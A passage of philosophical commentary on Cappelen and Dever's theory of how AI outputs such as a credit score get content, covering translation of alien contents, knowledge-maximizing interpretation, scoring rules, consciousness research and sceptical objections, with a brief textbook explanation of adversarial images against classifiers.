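Even if we decided that a system had alien content, we couldn't translate its outputs, because a translation needs the same content on both sides. Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives. One, which they call *bridging*, is to find contents of our own that correspond to the alien ones without being identical to them.

People can communicate without sharing identical contents, at least in easy cases. Gottlob Frege thought that two speakers probably never think of a person in exactly the same way, but can use the person's name to communicate if their ways of thinking are similar enough. Contents can also partly overlap. A description of a painting, for example, captures some of what the painting shows and omits the rest. An AI system's contents might likewise include ours and more, or be coarser than ours.

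Harder cases need a rule for mapping one kind of content to another. Suppose one community's words only express states of mind, while another's only describe the world. When someone in the first community cries "ouch", a member of the second can interpret her as reporting "I am in pain". The report doesn't have the same content as the cry, but interpreting her this way lets him respond sensibly.

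Cappelen and Dever's other example comes from a theory of Lewis's, on which the content of a thought is a property that the thinker ascribes to herself. If Lucie thinks "I am hungry", the content is just the property of being hungry. Someone who believes that contents are propositions can use the following rules to go back and forth:

- From the property P, ascribed by A to herself, go to the proposition that A has P.
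- From the proposition that p, go to the property of living in a world where p is true.

The first rule takes Lucie's thought to the proposition that Lucie is hungry. The second takes that proposition to the property of living in a world where Lucie is hungry. But Marc has this property too, even if he isn't hungry. Applying both rules therefore doesn't return the original content, because it loses the part that leads Lucie, but not Marc, to go to the kitchen. For many purposes the loss won't matter, since anyone who wants to know whether to cook for Lucie needs only the proposition.

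The purpose of a mapping determines which losses are acceptable. Cappelen and Dever would choose a mapping by asking what role a content plays, for instance in explaining action, and looking for one of our own contents that could play it. They apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. If an AI system has no concept of injury, its designers could look for a concept it does have that depends on similar facts about human flourishing. A near match might still be dangerous. For example, a concept that covered broken bones but not grief would agree with ours in most accidents but miss the harm of bereavement.

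### Integration and the two kinds of deference

The other approach, *integration*, is to acquire the alien contents ourselves. Researchers who use the data-mining system might introduce a new word, "gloobish", for the factor it has found. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways the word could depend on the system.

In *semantic deference*, a word's dependence on the system is part of what the word means. In Cappelen and Dever's example, "gloobish" would mean roughly "having whatever feature makes the system flash its red light". In *metasemantic deference*, the dependence only explains how the word got its meaning. If the system picks out the property P, "gloobish" means P, and the system and its light are not part of that meaning.

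Under semantic deference, the sentence "Some birds would have been gloobish even if nobody had built the system" is false when taken literally, because without the system there would have been no feature that it picked out. Under metasemantic deference it may well be true, since the birds could have had P anyway. Kripke made a similar point about Neptune, which could have existed without disturbing the orbits that the astronomer mentioned when he named it.

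Semantic deference is easy but provides very little understanding. One could define a new word, "iliadic", to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knew no Greek could use "iliadic" correctly without knowing what the poem says, just as she could quote the Greek without understanding it.

Metasemantic deference would make the alien content available in our language, but Cappelen and Dever see two obstacles. First, deferring to someone may involve respecting her and thinking she knows more, and an AI system may not be a proper object of respect or able to know things. Second, deference may transfer meaning between humans only because of how human languages work. If interaction with other users fixes the system's contents, people might acquire them by interacting with it for long enough. If the contents depend on a convention of truthfulness and trust, which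 AI systems may be unable to join, integrating them into our language may be impossible. So we need to know something about the alien metasemantics before we can tell whether integration will work.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, is more optimistic about what human language can represent. He imagines angels who use the word "flurg" for something that fits none of our categories. We could stipulate that a term F refers to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg". He calls this piggybacking. Eklund had already objected in his book that F would not represent the thing the way the angels do. Richardson answers that we could also stipulate that F has the relevant structure of the angels' word. He concedes that this may be impossible in practice but sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

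The second stipulation is much bolder than the first. A painter can stipulate that her canvas depicts whatever is in a sealed room, but she can't make it match the arrangement of the furniture by stipulation. Someone has to produce the structure, and it isn't clear that people could do so if they couldn't think as the angels do. Richardson himself holds that such languages are alien in how they are understood. A person understands a word *indirectly* if she knows that it means a certain thing, and *directly* if hearing it makes her think of that thing. He argues that humans could understand an alien language indirectly but might lack the mental resources to understand it directly.

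Cappelen and Dever connect these problems with European data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Suppose SmartCredit rejects Lucie because of a feature of her finances that no human category captures. The bank could truthfully tell her that she is gloobish, but that would give her no idea what to change. It could instead name the closest human category, perhaps "too much short-term debt". That might be a fair explanation for most rejected applicants, but Lucie might pay off all her short-term debt and still be gloobish.

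## What decides how far to abstract

Even if people and machines share a level of description, several theories at that level may avoid both chauvinism and liberalism. For example, training might anchor SmartCredit's output to the property the labellers had in mind on one theory, and to whatever property best fits the network's scores on another. Both avoid chauvinism because they don't require pointing or a naming ceremony, and both avoid liberalism because they don't give content to wet pavement. But they can imply different answers about whether "high risk" is false of a freelancer who has repaid every loan, so the theorist needs another way to choose between them.

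Cappelen and Dever decide how far to abstract by asking which theory would give us the most knowledge. They adapt this principle from the last chapter of Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), where he proposed it for people.

### Alex, Bea and Ceres

In the simplest form of Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should interpret a speaker so that as many of the speaker's beliefs as possible are true. Williamson thinks she should try to interpret the speaker so that as many of them as possible are *knowledge*, and he uses a case of mistaken judgement to show the difference.

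Alex (not the owner of the pet rock) believes he can tell people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and decides that she is honest, generous and brave. She is none of these things, but Ceres, a woman in New Zealand whom Alex has never heard of, is all three.

| What Alex says | If "she" is Bea | If "she" is Ceres |
|---|---|---|
| "She is honest" | false | true, but he doesn't know it |
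| "She is generous" | false | true, but he doesn't know it |
| "She is brave" | false | true, but he doesn't know it |
| "She is in front of me" | true, and he knows it | false |

An interpreter who counts true beliefs should say that Alex is talking about Ceres, because three of Alex's beliefs are true of Ceres and only one is true of Bea. That is plainly wrong. If she counts knowledge instead, she should choose Bea. Alex knows one thing about Bea and nothing about Ceres, because Alex can see where Bea is but can't learn anyone's character from a face.

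Someone who prefers to count truths could reply that Alex must have noticed other things about Bea, such as her green coat and the chair she is sitting on. With enough of these beliefs, counting truths would also pick out Bea. But a less observant Alex would then be talking about a stranger on the other side of the world, which is no more plausible.

Williamson thinks this principle explains why externalism is correct. Sight connects Alex causally with Bea and also lets him know things about her. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, Williamson says that a causal relation to an object is a channel for reference only if it is also a channel for gaining knowledge about it. This helps with the problem that Lucie's 550 is related to far too many things. For example, the number depends on the data centre's electricity supply, but nobody could learn much about the supply from it.

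### Whose knowledge counts

Williamson's version is hard to apply to SmartCredit. If SmartCredit doesn't know anything, it knows equally little on every interpretation, so we can't use the principle to choose between them.

Cappelen and Dever instead propose maximizing the *interpreter's* knowledge. They would choose the theory of content that leaves us knowing the most after we use it to interpret the system. They reason that people attribute content to AI systems largely to learn from them. They add that AI systems, if they have interests, might prefer to interpret us and one another by a different principle, perhaps one that maximizes their own knowledge or power.

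The revised principle gives the same result for Alex. If we take him to be talking about Bea, we can learn from him who is in front of him. If we take him to be talking about Ceres, we gain three true beliefs about her, but they aren't knowledge, because they rest on a method that doesn't work.

### Two ways to score a network

Cappelen and Dever apply the principle to a choice that engineers make during training. SmartCredit might output a probability of 0.8 that Lucie is high risk and 0.2 that she is low risk, rather than simply labeling her high risk. The engineers then need a rule for measuring how far this output is from the correct label.

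One such rule, the *Brier score*, compares each of the two probabilities with the right answer, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other. It squares the two differences and adds them. Another, the *log-loss score*, depends on the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. If p is that probability, the penalties for one applicant are:

Brier: 2(1 − p)²

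Log-loss: −log₁₀ p

A lower score is better under both rules. Suppose an applicant is in fact high risk and the network gives that category a very small probability.

| Probability of "high risk" | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

Lowering the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the Brier penalty by less than 2 per cent and the log-loss penalty by 50 per cent. The Brier penalty can never exceed 2, while the log-loss penalty has no upper limit. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly.

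Yet both rules favour the true probabilities. Suppose 30 out of 100 applicants are high risk, and nothing in their data distinguishes them from the other 70. If the network gives all of them the same probability x of being high risk, the average penalties are:

Brier: 0.3 × 2(1 − x)² + 0.7 × 2x²

Log-loss: −0.3 log₁₀ x − 0.7 log₁₀(1 − x)

Both average penalties are smallest when x is 0.3. The Brier penalty is 0.42, compared with 0.50 when x is 0.1, and the log-loss penalty is about 0.27, compared with 0.33.

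So the choice of rule matters only if the network can't reach the true probabilities. Suppose training could produce only two versions of the network. For 100 applicants, the first gives the correct category a probability of 0.99 in 95 cases and 0.001 in the other five. The second gives it 0.75 every time. The first version has the better total Brier score, about 10.0 against 12.5, but the worse total log loss, about 15.4 against 12.5.

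In Cappelen and Dever's example, SmartCredit has particular trouble with bitcoin speculators, because their social media accounts reveal less about their creditworthiness than other people's do. It is often very confident that a risky speculator is safe or a safe one is risky. Suppose that on one theory of anchoring, the output stands for the simplest property that gives a reliably low Brier score when compared with the labels, and that another theory uses log-loss instead. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the output means "high risk" on the Brier theory and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a bitcoin speculator" on the log-loss theory.

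They stipulate this result rather than derive it, but something similar could happen in practice. A network trained to avoid confident mistakes might give every speculator a probability of about 0.5. If the bank displays "high risk" for anyone above 0.4, every speculator gets that label, including the safe ones.

The mixed property is weaker than being high risk, since every high-risk person has it and so does every safe speculator. If very few applicants are speculators, the bank learns more by reading the output as "high risk", which is nearly always true and implies the mixed claim. But suppose half of the applicants with the label are speculators, and half of those speculators are safe. Then "high risk" is false of at least a quarter of the people given the label, and the bank could hardly claim to know who is high risk. On the mixed reading, it could at least know something weaker about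 them.

Cappelen and Dever think the bank's policy matters too. Suppose Simon speculates in bitcoin and Lucie doesn't. If the bank never lends to speculators, it needs SmartCredit's output only for Lucie. They argue that being high risk is a good reason to refuse her, but being either a speculator or high risk isn't, so this policy supports reading the label as "high risk". If the bank does lend to speculators, it also has to classify Simon, and it can know that the label is true of him only if the label means "either a speculator or high risk".

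The argument about Lucie is doubtful. A bank that refuses speculators must be able to identify them. If it knows that Lucie isn't one, it can infer that she is high risk from the mixed claim, so it learns the same thing about her on either reading. We therefore have to consider what else the interpreter knows when we compare two readings by how much knowledge they yield.

### Meanings that follow our interests

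On this principle, two banks with different lending policies could install identical copies of SmartCredit and get outputs with different contents. An externalist may not mind that, but it is stranger for the content to change just because users' interests change.

Cappelen and Dever describe a system that receives data about the US economy and reports on the economic outlook. At first its reports are about the United States, the dominant source of its information. Later it concentrates on the figures from California, perhaps because they are the most useful for prediction, although it still receives all the others. Its reports become more accurate about California but remain good enough about the country as a whole. Cappelen and Dever say that whether the reports are now about California depends on whether we care more about precise or general knowledge, and on what we plan to do with it.

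They say much the same about a system that assesses guilt for the police. If the police give it data about a whole crime family, a verdict of "guilty" might be about the family or particular members, depending on how the police use it to investigate further.

But users can have different interests at the same time. Suppose a federal official and a Californian grocer read the same forecast of economic growth. California's economy then grows while the country's shrinks. The forecast was true if it was about California and false if it was about the country, and neither reader has an obvious right to decide which it was about. A headline in a national newspaper doesn't raise this problem. It is about the national economy because the journalist meant it that way, even if the grocer cares only about California.

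It would also be odd if last year's forecasts changed their meaning because this year's users had moved to California. A defender of the principle could avoid this by counting only the interests people had when the system produced the output. She could also count the settled purpose people run the system for, and ignore what individual readers happen to want. This makes the principle more plausible, but the system's purpose then largely determines what the output means, as in teleosemantics.

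### Room for error

We can learn a lot from someone who is always wrong. Suppose an angler reports every fish he catches as twice its real length. When he says a fish was forty centimetres long, friends who know his habit learn that it was twenty. He still said forty, and what he said was false, even if taking his "forty" to mean twenty might seem to give his friends the most knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever can answer that their principle selects a general theory of content, not a separate reading for each remark. A theory that keeps the usual meanings of number words gives a community far more knowledge than one that changes them for every angler. The friends can still work out the true length by treating a false statement as evidence.

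This answer works less well for SmartCredit, which doesn't share a language with millions of others. Suppose it reproduces the assessors' prejudice, so that a fifth of the people it marks as high risk are freelancers who have repaid all their loans. If the output means "high risk", it is wrong so often that the bank probably doesn't know it is true of anyone. If it means "high risk or freelance", it is true every time, and the bank can rely on it. So the principle seems to favour the second reading, which leaves the freelancers with no grounds for complaint.

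One reply is that the bank has little use for knowing that someone is either high risk or freelance. Cappelen and Dever let an output's use affect its content, so they could give that knowledge less weight. But then the principle would be to maximize *useful* knowledge, and people may disagree about what is useful. For example, a bank that wants an excuse to avoid freelancers would find the mixed claim very useful.

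A related problem arises when programmers retrain a default detector on how much money each of its answers cost the bank. Suppose the old version made four mistakes in a hundred loans, including approving a borrower who defaulted on $300,000. The new version makes ten mistakes, each costing $2,000. It is worse at detecting defaults. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it may now detect *costly* defaults, in which case it isn't really making more mistakes.

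That is reasonable when the programmers deliberately change what they want the system to detect, but less so when a company discovers a pattern of mistakes and then announces that its system was detecting something else all along. To tell these cases apart, the theorist needs a standard set before the results came in. The principle allows such a standard, but appealing to the interpreter's knowledge doesn't provide one.

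### Where justification stops

Someone can always ask why we should maximize knowledge rather than truth or profit. An answer would belong one level above meta-metasemantics, and someone could ask for a justification of that answer too. Cappelen and Dever endorse this endless hierarchy of theories. They don't think the questions run out just because people can follow only a few levels. They would be fairly comfortable treating knowledge maximization as a starting point, since an argument in a short book has to stop somewhere, and they encourage readers who prefer another principle to try it.

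An explanation can leave something further unexplained without this being a problem. An investigator can explain a fire by a short circuit without explaining why the wiring was faulty. It becomes a problem when people disagree at the level where the explanation stops. Williamson disagrees with Cappelen and Dever about whose knowledge matters, and Cappelen and Dever settle this by appealing to why people attribute content to AI systems. But Lucie and the bank attribute content for different reasons. She wants to find out whether the bank has treated her unfairly, and the bank wants to make money. It isn't clear which of them is "the interpreter".

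Appealing to an interpreter raises the same regress that Shea pointed out for thoughts. The interpreter can't know anything unless her own beliefs have content, and that content can't always depend on what a further interpreter would learn. Cappelen and Dever can avoid the regress by applying their principle only to AI systems and perhaps Williamson's to people, whose knowledge doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. They would then have one principle for people and another for machines. A single theory of how content gets fixed might still cover both, though the reason for accepting it would differ between them.

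### Other ways to choose

One could ask which contents best explain and predict what a system does, instead of asking what we would learn from it. Dennett and Shea want content to play a role close to this. The theorist can then also give the same reason for attributing content to people, animals and machines, because all of them do things that need explaining.

Different questions about behaviour call for different contents. Cappelen and Dever imagine a later version of the loan system whose only feedback is the bank's financial health. It works very well, and the head of the bank asks what it looks for in an application. One possible answer is that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, but if a human adviser said this, we would think he was hiding something. He must be looking for some other feature of the applications, and using it because it goes with better finances.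 To predict which loans the system will approve, we need to know what feature it uses, and the goal of improving the bank's finances explains why it uses that feature.

If theorists chose a reading only by how well it predicts a system's outputs, they would often choose one that makes those outputs correct. "High risk or freelance" predicts SmartCredit's labels better than "high risk" does, because reliable freelancers also get the label. A theorist who wants to call those labels mistakes needs a standard of success, and there is more than one candidate for SmartCredit.

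Another possibility is to look for a natural kind. If nature contains a real division between things with content and things without it, the theorist should abstract just far enough to reach that division, whatever people's interests are. Chemists did something similar when they decided that fool's gold wasn't gold.

Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, discuss a similar need for better tests of consciousness. Everyday tests, such as whether someone can report an experience, are especially problematic for infants and people with brain damage. The natural-kind approach is to look for other features that usually accompany these reports in healthy adults, then check whether they still occur together in the difficult cases. If they do, they may have a common underlying cause. For content, the features might include correcting mistakes, using the same information for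 several purposes and combining old information in new ways.

SmartCredit would probably have few of these features, and a general-purpose language model more. However, these features may not all come from one kind of thing. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. If content were like jade, no natural division would determine which level of abstraction the theorist should choose. Even if content in general were a natural kind, Lucie couldn't use that to work out whether her score is about risk or profit, since a state about either would belong to the kind.

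In some cases people may simply have to decide. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about the contents of AI outputs have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on what communities of speakers decide as they get used to these systems. Perhaps in a hundred years people will have settled habits of interpretation.

One of their examples is Lockdown, an imaginary system that indicates whether it is safe to go outdoors. When Albert uses it in Oslo, "safe" means safe in Oslo. But if he checks it on a train to Stockholm, the output might be about the place the train is passing through or about his destination, and the system's history may not determine which. A convention could settle it, much as people settled what "noon" means for travellers by agreeing on time zones.

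This solution works well for an output that people are free to use however they like, but it is less convincing when something already depends on the answer. If a bank and its customers agreed tomorrow that "high risk" included all freelancers, that wouldn't show that last year's labels were correct. It is also unclear whether a decision could give content to a state inside the network, rather than to the words on a screen. Those who compare content to money may think it could, since people can turn paper into money by treating it as money. But a teleosemanticist would say that the frog's visual state was about food or small dark things before anyone had an opinion on it.

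It also matters who decides. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, discusses *conceptual engineering*, in which philosophers try to design better concepts instead of only analysing the ones people have. He asks who has the authority to say that one concept is better than another, and how its designers would get anyone to use it. Banks would have an advantage in any dispute over what "high risk" means, since they print the letters. Regulators or courts could give applicants a say, but they might aim at fairness or convenience, and neither aim need lead to the reading that gives people the most knowledge.

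### The same difficulty about consciousness

Researchers who study consciousness face a very similar problem. In *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, Shevlin (2021) points out that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to animals and machines, because these are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture as humans. He calls this the *specificity problem*.

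According to *global workspace theory*, for example, information becomes conscious, roughly, when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's paper, asks how simple this broadcast could be and whether it has to involve particular human abilities, such as planning or self-awareness. Perhaps only humans are conscious if every human detail is necessary, but even an office mailing list might be conscious if any broadcast is enough. Evidence from people can't easily settle the matter, because the broadcast and the human abilities occur together in healthy adults.

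Shevlin examines four approaches to the problem and then a fifth, Jonathan Birch's *theory-light* approach, which assumes only that consciousness probably helps with a group of abilities. These might include learning to connect two events separated by a short gap, or learning to reverse a rule that no longer works. The more of these abilities an animal has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. Shevlin defends a modified version, the *modest theoretical approach*, in which researchers can use detailed theories and this broader kind of evidence to correct each other.

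More recent work takes up the same problem for AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) argues that theories of consciousness often treat the human case as primary without saying so, and that AI offers a stringent test of whether they are general. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) says it is unclear how strictly to apply requirements developed for humans. The model uses fairly general versions of the theories. For global workspace theory, for example, it uses the features that distinguish the theory from its rivals rather than any detailed version of it. This generality makes the theories easier to apply to machines but also makes liberalism more likely.

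Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, don't choose a single level. They distinguish five, which run from outward behaviour, through computation and physical causal structure, to the living organism and its relations with its environment. For each level, they estimate how likely a system is to be conscious if that level is the one that matters. They then weight each estimate by how confident they are that it does:

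overall probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅

Here pᵢ is the estimate for level i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. If there were only two levels, and a system scored 0.6 on computation and 0.01 on being like a living organism, giving computation a weight of 0.7 would make the overall probability 0.423. Giving it a weight of 0.3 would make the overall probability 0.187, with the same evidence about the system.

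For current language models, Chandaria and colleagues get results from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the weights and on how they read the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and isn't an established estimate. They also say that the specificity problem recurs in every test they use. For instance, to ask whether a machine has a global workspace, one must first decide how much of the human version is essential. So someone who spreads their confidence over several levels must still choose how far to abstract within each.

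There may also be no right level of abstraction. Peter Carruthers, who accepts a version of global workspace theory, argues in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) that there is no fact of the matter about whether many animals are conscious. He thinks that we identify consciousness from our own case and that nothing determines whether the concept applies to minds that share only part of our architecture. Jonathan Birch reaches a related conclusion, on the assumption that consciousness is a physical property whose nature we can discover only by investigation. Several properties occur together in fully conscious humans but separately in other animals, so he argues that nothing determines which of them "consciousness" refers to. The moral status of many animals would then be indeterminate too.

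This argument carries over easily to content. In people, states that have content usually also have a history of use or learning, a function, and a place in a sensible interpretation of the person's behaviour. "Content" might therefore be indeterminate between these features, only some of which SmartCredit's output has. This indeterminacy would be less disturbing for content than for consciousness, because Lewis already allowed that a person's beliefs are indeterminate where the best interpretations of that person tie, and because a number's lack of a definite meaning does not in itself make anyone suffer.

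The proposed solutions carry over less well. A group of abilities, or a weighted average over levels, might help to decide whether a system has content but not which content it has, and nobody can average "high risk" with "unprofitable". A regulator could still use probabilities to handle a complaint. If she is 70 per cent confident that the output means "high risk" and 30 per cent confident that it means "high risk or freelance", she should be 70 per cent confident that the output is false of a reliable freelancer. But this makes sense only if there is already a fact about what the output means, and not if people have yet to decide.

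Knowledge maximization doesn't transfer in the other direction either. Although it may be reasonable to choose a meaning for the 550 partly because we would learn the most from it, it wouldn't be reasonable to conclude that a crab feels pain because that assumption would be the most informative for us. Most people think that what the crab feels doesn't depend on our interests, and anyone who thinks the same about content has a reason to reject Cappelen and Dever's principle.

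## Whether there is content to explain

Every way of choosing a level of abstraction assumes that the system has content for the theory to describe. Cappelen and Dever make this assumption openly. To explain how SmartCredit's output comes to stand for being high risk, they assume that SmartCredit is a high-risk detector and ask what could make it one. Someone who doubts that the output stands for anything will object that Cappelen and Dever have assumed what they needed to prove.

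Nikhil Mahant identifies a similar assumption in his *Philosophical Quarterly* review of Cappelen and Dever's book. He says their "essential premise" is that the outputs of modern neural networks *seem* to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. He describes the book's task as explaining how the outputs have the contents they seem to have. But this assumes that the outputs do have those contents, which does not follow from their seeming to. If they only seem to have them, the question is why they seem to.

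SmartCredit's 550 does seem to be about Lucie's credit. A human assessor who studied her finances and wrote 550 would have been judging her credit, and SmartCredit's number goes in the same box on the same form. But this appearance depends partly on what people believe about the number's source. If Lucie learned that the bank had drawn her score from a hat, it would stop seeming to be about her finances, even though the form would look the same.

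Whether the assumption begs the question depends on what Cappelen and Dever want to conclude. Their reasoning about the predicate has roughly this form:

1. SmartCredit's output stands for being high risk.
2. The best explanation is that training tied the output to that property.
3. So training can give an output content.

Someone who accepts the first step can learn something from this reasoning, since it isn't obvious that training could do such a thing. But it gives a sceptic no reason to accept that step. Similarly, an art historian may assume that a painting is genuine when she explains how it came to be in a particular castle, but her explanation isn't evidence that it is genuine.

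Cappelen and Dever argue in their defence that the best way to test scepticism is to try to build an account of AI content. If every serious attempt fails, the sceptic's case is stronger, but if one succeeds, she has to say what is missing from it. This is a sensible reason to start work without first refuting the sceptic.

However, the attempt tests scepticism only if it could fail, and a theorist who may remove details from a human theory can usually avoid failure. SmartCredit had no deferential intention and didn't act, so its labellers' intentions and the bank's actions counted instead. With enough of these replacements, almost any device would pass. A stricter test would fix some results beforehand, for instance that the account must exclude a coin-sorting machine and imply that a reliable freelancer's bad score is a mistake. By that standard, the anchoring account does only moderately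 well. It gets the freelancer's case right by appealing to the labellers' aims, but a sceptic could agree that the labellers had something in mind and still deny that the network's output means it.

### Outputs as evidence

In a dialogue near the start of their book, Cappelen and Dever have an imaginary sceptic argue that nobody needs a theory of what AI outputs mean. On one version of this position, the outputs have no content and are simply evidence, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, so a nurse can infer from its height that a patient has a fever without treating it as a message.

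A bank could use SmartCredit in the same way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants will default if they get a loan. SmartCredit marks 80 of these people "high risk", along with 90 of the 900 who would repay. The bank can then work out how probable default is for someone with the label:

P(default | label) = 80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 0.47

For someone without the label, the probability is 20/830, or about 0.02. This is all the bank needs to set its interest rates. If the label meant "will default", it would be false of 90 of the 170 people who have it. The label could still be very useful to the bank, and on the evidence-only view the bank never has to ask whether the label is true.

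This view is simpler than anchoring, mental files and predication combined, and it still gives Lucie two grounds for complaint. Suppose that 60 of the 170 people with the label are freelancers and that only three of them would default. The label then indicates a 5 per cent chance of default for a freelancer and a 70 per cent chance for anyone else. If Lucie is a freelancer, she can complain that the bank has drawn a bad conclusion from its evidence. If the bank states in its rejection letter that she is a bad risk, she can also complain about the letter, because the bank has made a claim about her that can be false.

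But she can't say that the 550 itself is wrong. If SmartCredit's output is only evidence, the mistake is always somebody's inference from it.

The comparison with a thermometer helps the sceptic less than it first appears to. The manufacturer marks numbers on the glass to indicate temperature on a shared scale, and if the thermometer shows 41 degrees for a healthy child, the nurse will say that the reading is wrong. So the height of the mercury may be mere evidence, but the reading of 41 has a content that comes from the people who marked the glass. SmartCredit's score is also a number on a scale that people chose for a purpose. A sceptic can accept that the scale gives the number a meaning and still insist that nothing in the network has one, but this is a narrower claim than saying that the output has no content.

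### The stop-sign detector

Cappelen and Dever reply to the sceptic using the example of a system that recognises stop signs. The sceptic may say that we know it reliably detects stop signs and that its reliability is all we care about. Cappelen and Dever answer that calling it a stop-sign detector already specifies which property it tracks. In ordinary photographs, stop signs also have a certain arrangement of red and white patches, and perhaps some finer pattern that people can't see. A system that reliably picks out one of these will usually pick out the others, so its record on ordinary photographs doesn't show which of them it detects.

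*Adversarial images*, which somebody has altered in order to defeat a classifier, show that the difference can matter. A simple classifier might multiply each number in a photograph by a weight and add up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose it outputs "stop sign" whenever s is above 0. An attacker can change every xᵢ by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change lowers the total. The score then falls by

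ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the photograph consists of 100,000 numbers between 0 and 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and ε is 0.005, the score falls by 5. A stop sign that had scored 4 now scores −1, although no single change is visible. Real classifiers are more complicated than a simple sum, but they often behave much like one when the changes are small.

Attackers can also alter the sign instead of the photograph. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames, though a human driver would still have seen a stop sign.

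The stickers caused the system to make a mistake if it was detecting stop signs, but if it was detecting some pattern of patches that stop signs normally have, it may have been right that the pattern was missing. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the sceptic can't call the system reliable without taking a position on what it detects, which is the question she hoped to avoid.

The sceptic has a good answer to this, because the same evidence can support many claims at once, and nobody has to choose between them. The output "stop sign" might make it 99 per cent probable that there is a stop sign ahead and 99.9 per cent probable that there is a certain pattern of patches. On a road where vandals put stickers on the signs, the system will miss many signs, so the absence of that output is weaker evidence that there is no sign. A car manufacturer ought to know this, but it can find out by testing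 the system on such roads, without a theory of content.

So the reply works against someone who calls the system a detector and means that it has one particular target, but it doesn't refute a sceptic who talks only about probabilities. That sceptic has to give up the claim that the system misidentified the sign, but she can still say that it failed to do what its engineers built it for. This is close to Cappelen and Dever's own appeal to function, and the disagreement is then about whether failing at such a task is enough to make an output *false*.

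The reply also affects Cappelen and Dever's own starting assumption that SmartCredit is a high-risk detector, which small changes to an applicant's data could put in doubt in the same way. Suppose that Lucie's score rises from 550 to 720 when she changes the time of day she posts on social media, though her ability to repay stays the same. Perhaps SmartCredit detects high risk and misclassified her, or it was detecting some pattern in people's accounts that usually goes with high risk. Cappelen and Dever can't treat "SmartCredit is a high-risk detector" as an observation that comes before any theory if they don't let the sceptic treat claims about stop signs that way.

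This is less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever's finished theory, on which the property the output is about depends on the training, the labellers' aims and the output's use. None of these changes when Lucie posts at breakfast instead of midnight, so the fragile score can still mean "high risk" and be false. It would be much harder to identify a mistake here on a purely internal theory, where the output means whatever pattern produces it. But the sceptic may then ask what purpose the content serves. If the network responds to one property while its content concerns another, someone who wants to predict the next score should ignore the content. Cappelen and Dever would presumably reply that we use content to judge when to correct the system, not to predict what it will do next.

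Cappelen and Dever's principle of maximizing the interpreter's knowledge weakens this defence. If thousands of applicants learned the trick and changed their posting times, the bank would no longer learn much about risk from the scores and might learn more by reading them as reports about people's online habits. To keep the original meaning, Cappelen and Dever would have to give the system's purpose more weight than what the bank can currently learn from it.

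### Observing what ChatGPT does

Four years after the SmartCredit book, Cappelen and Dever took a different approach to whether AI systems have content at all. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. On their view, it makes assertions, asks questions and gives commands, and it has beliefs, desires and plans. They set consciousness aside and describe their defence of this radical view as tentative.

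Their argument has an observation and a set of general connections between mental features. The observation is that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it tells them that Paris is the capital of France. If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and corrects its answer. From small facts of this kind, Cappelen and Dever infer the rest:

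- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
- Anything that can be relied on for right answers to many different questions about a subject has knowledge of that subject.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
- Anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
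- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Many functionalists would say that such connections are part of the nature of the states, for example that a belief just is a state that combines with desires to produce actions. Cappelen and Dever need only the weaker claim that one feature is good evidence for the next, and they don't rely on functionalism or any similar theory. When we see somebody act, it is reasonable to suppose that she intended to, whatever intention turns out to be.

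Unlike anthropocentric abstraction, this argument doesn't start with a human theory, so it doesn't need to loosen one. Cappelen and Dever compare our knowledge of ChatGPT with our knowledge of other people. We know that our friends have beliefs, and we didn't learn this by applying a philosophical theory or examining their brains.

The 2025 conclusion is also much stronger than their earlier claims. In the paper on alien content, they suggested that familiar AI systems might have beliefs only by analogy and nothing much like desires. If ChatGPT has ordinary beliefs and intentions, theorists may be able to apply theories such as Grice's to its words without first removing the references to belief and intention.

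The book defends the observation against people who think it is really theory, or illusion. One objection is that "ChatGPT understood my question" is loose talk, like saying that it is three o'clock at two minutes to three. Cappelen and Dever point out that someone who says it is three o'clock will usually correct herself if it matters ("well, two minutes to"), and can add a word such as "exactly" to show that she is speaking strictly. It is much less clear what people would say instead if pressed about ChatGPT, or what the strict version of the claim would be.

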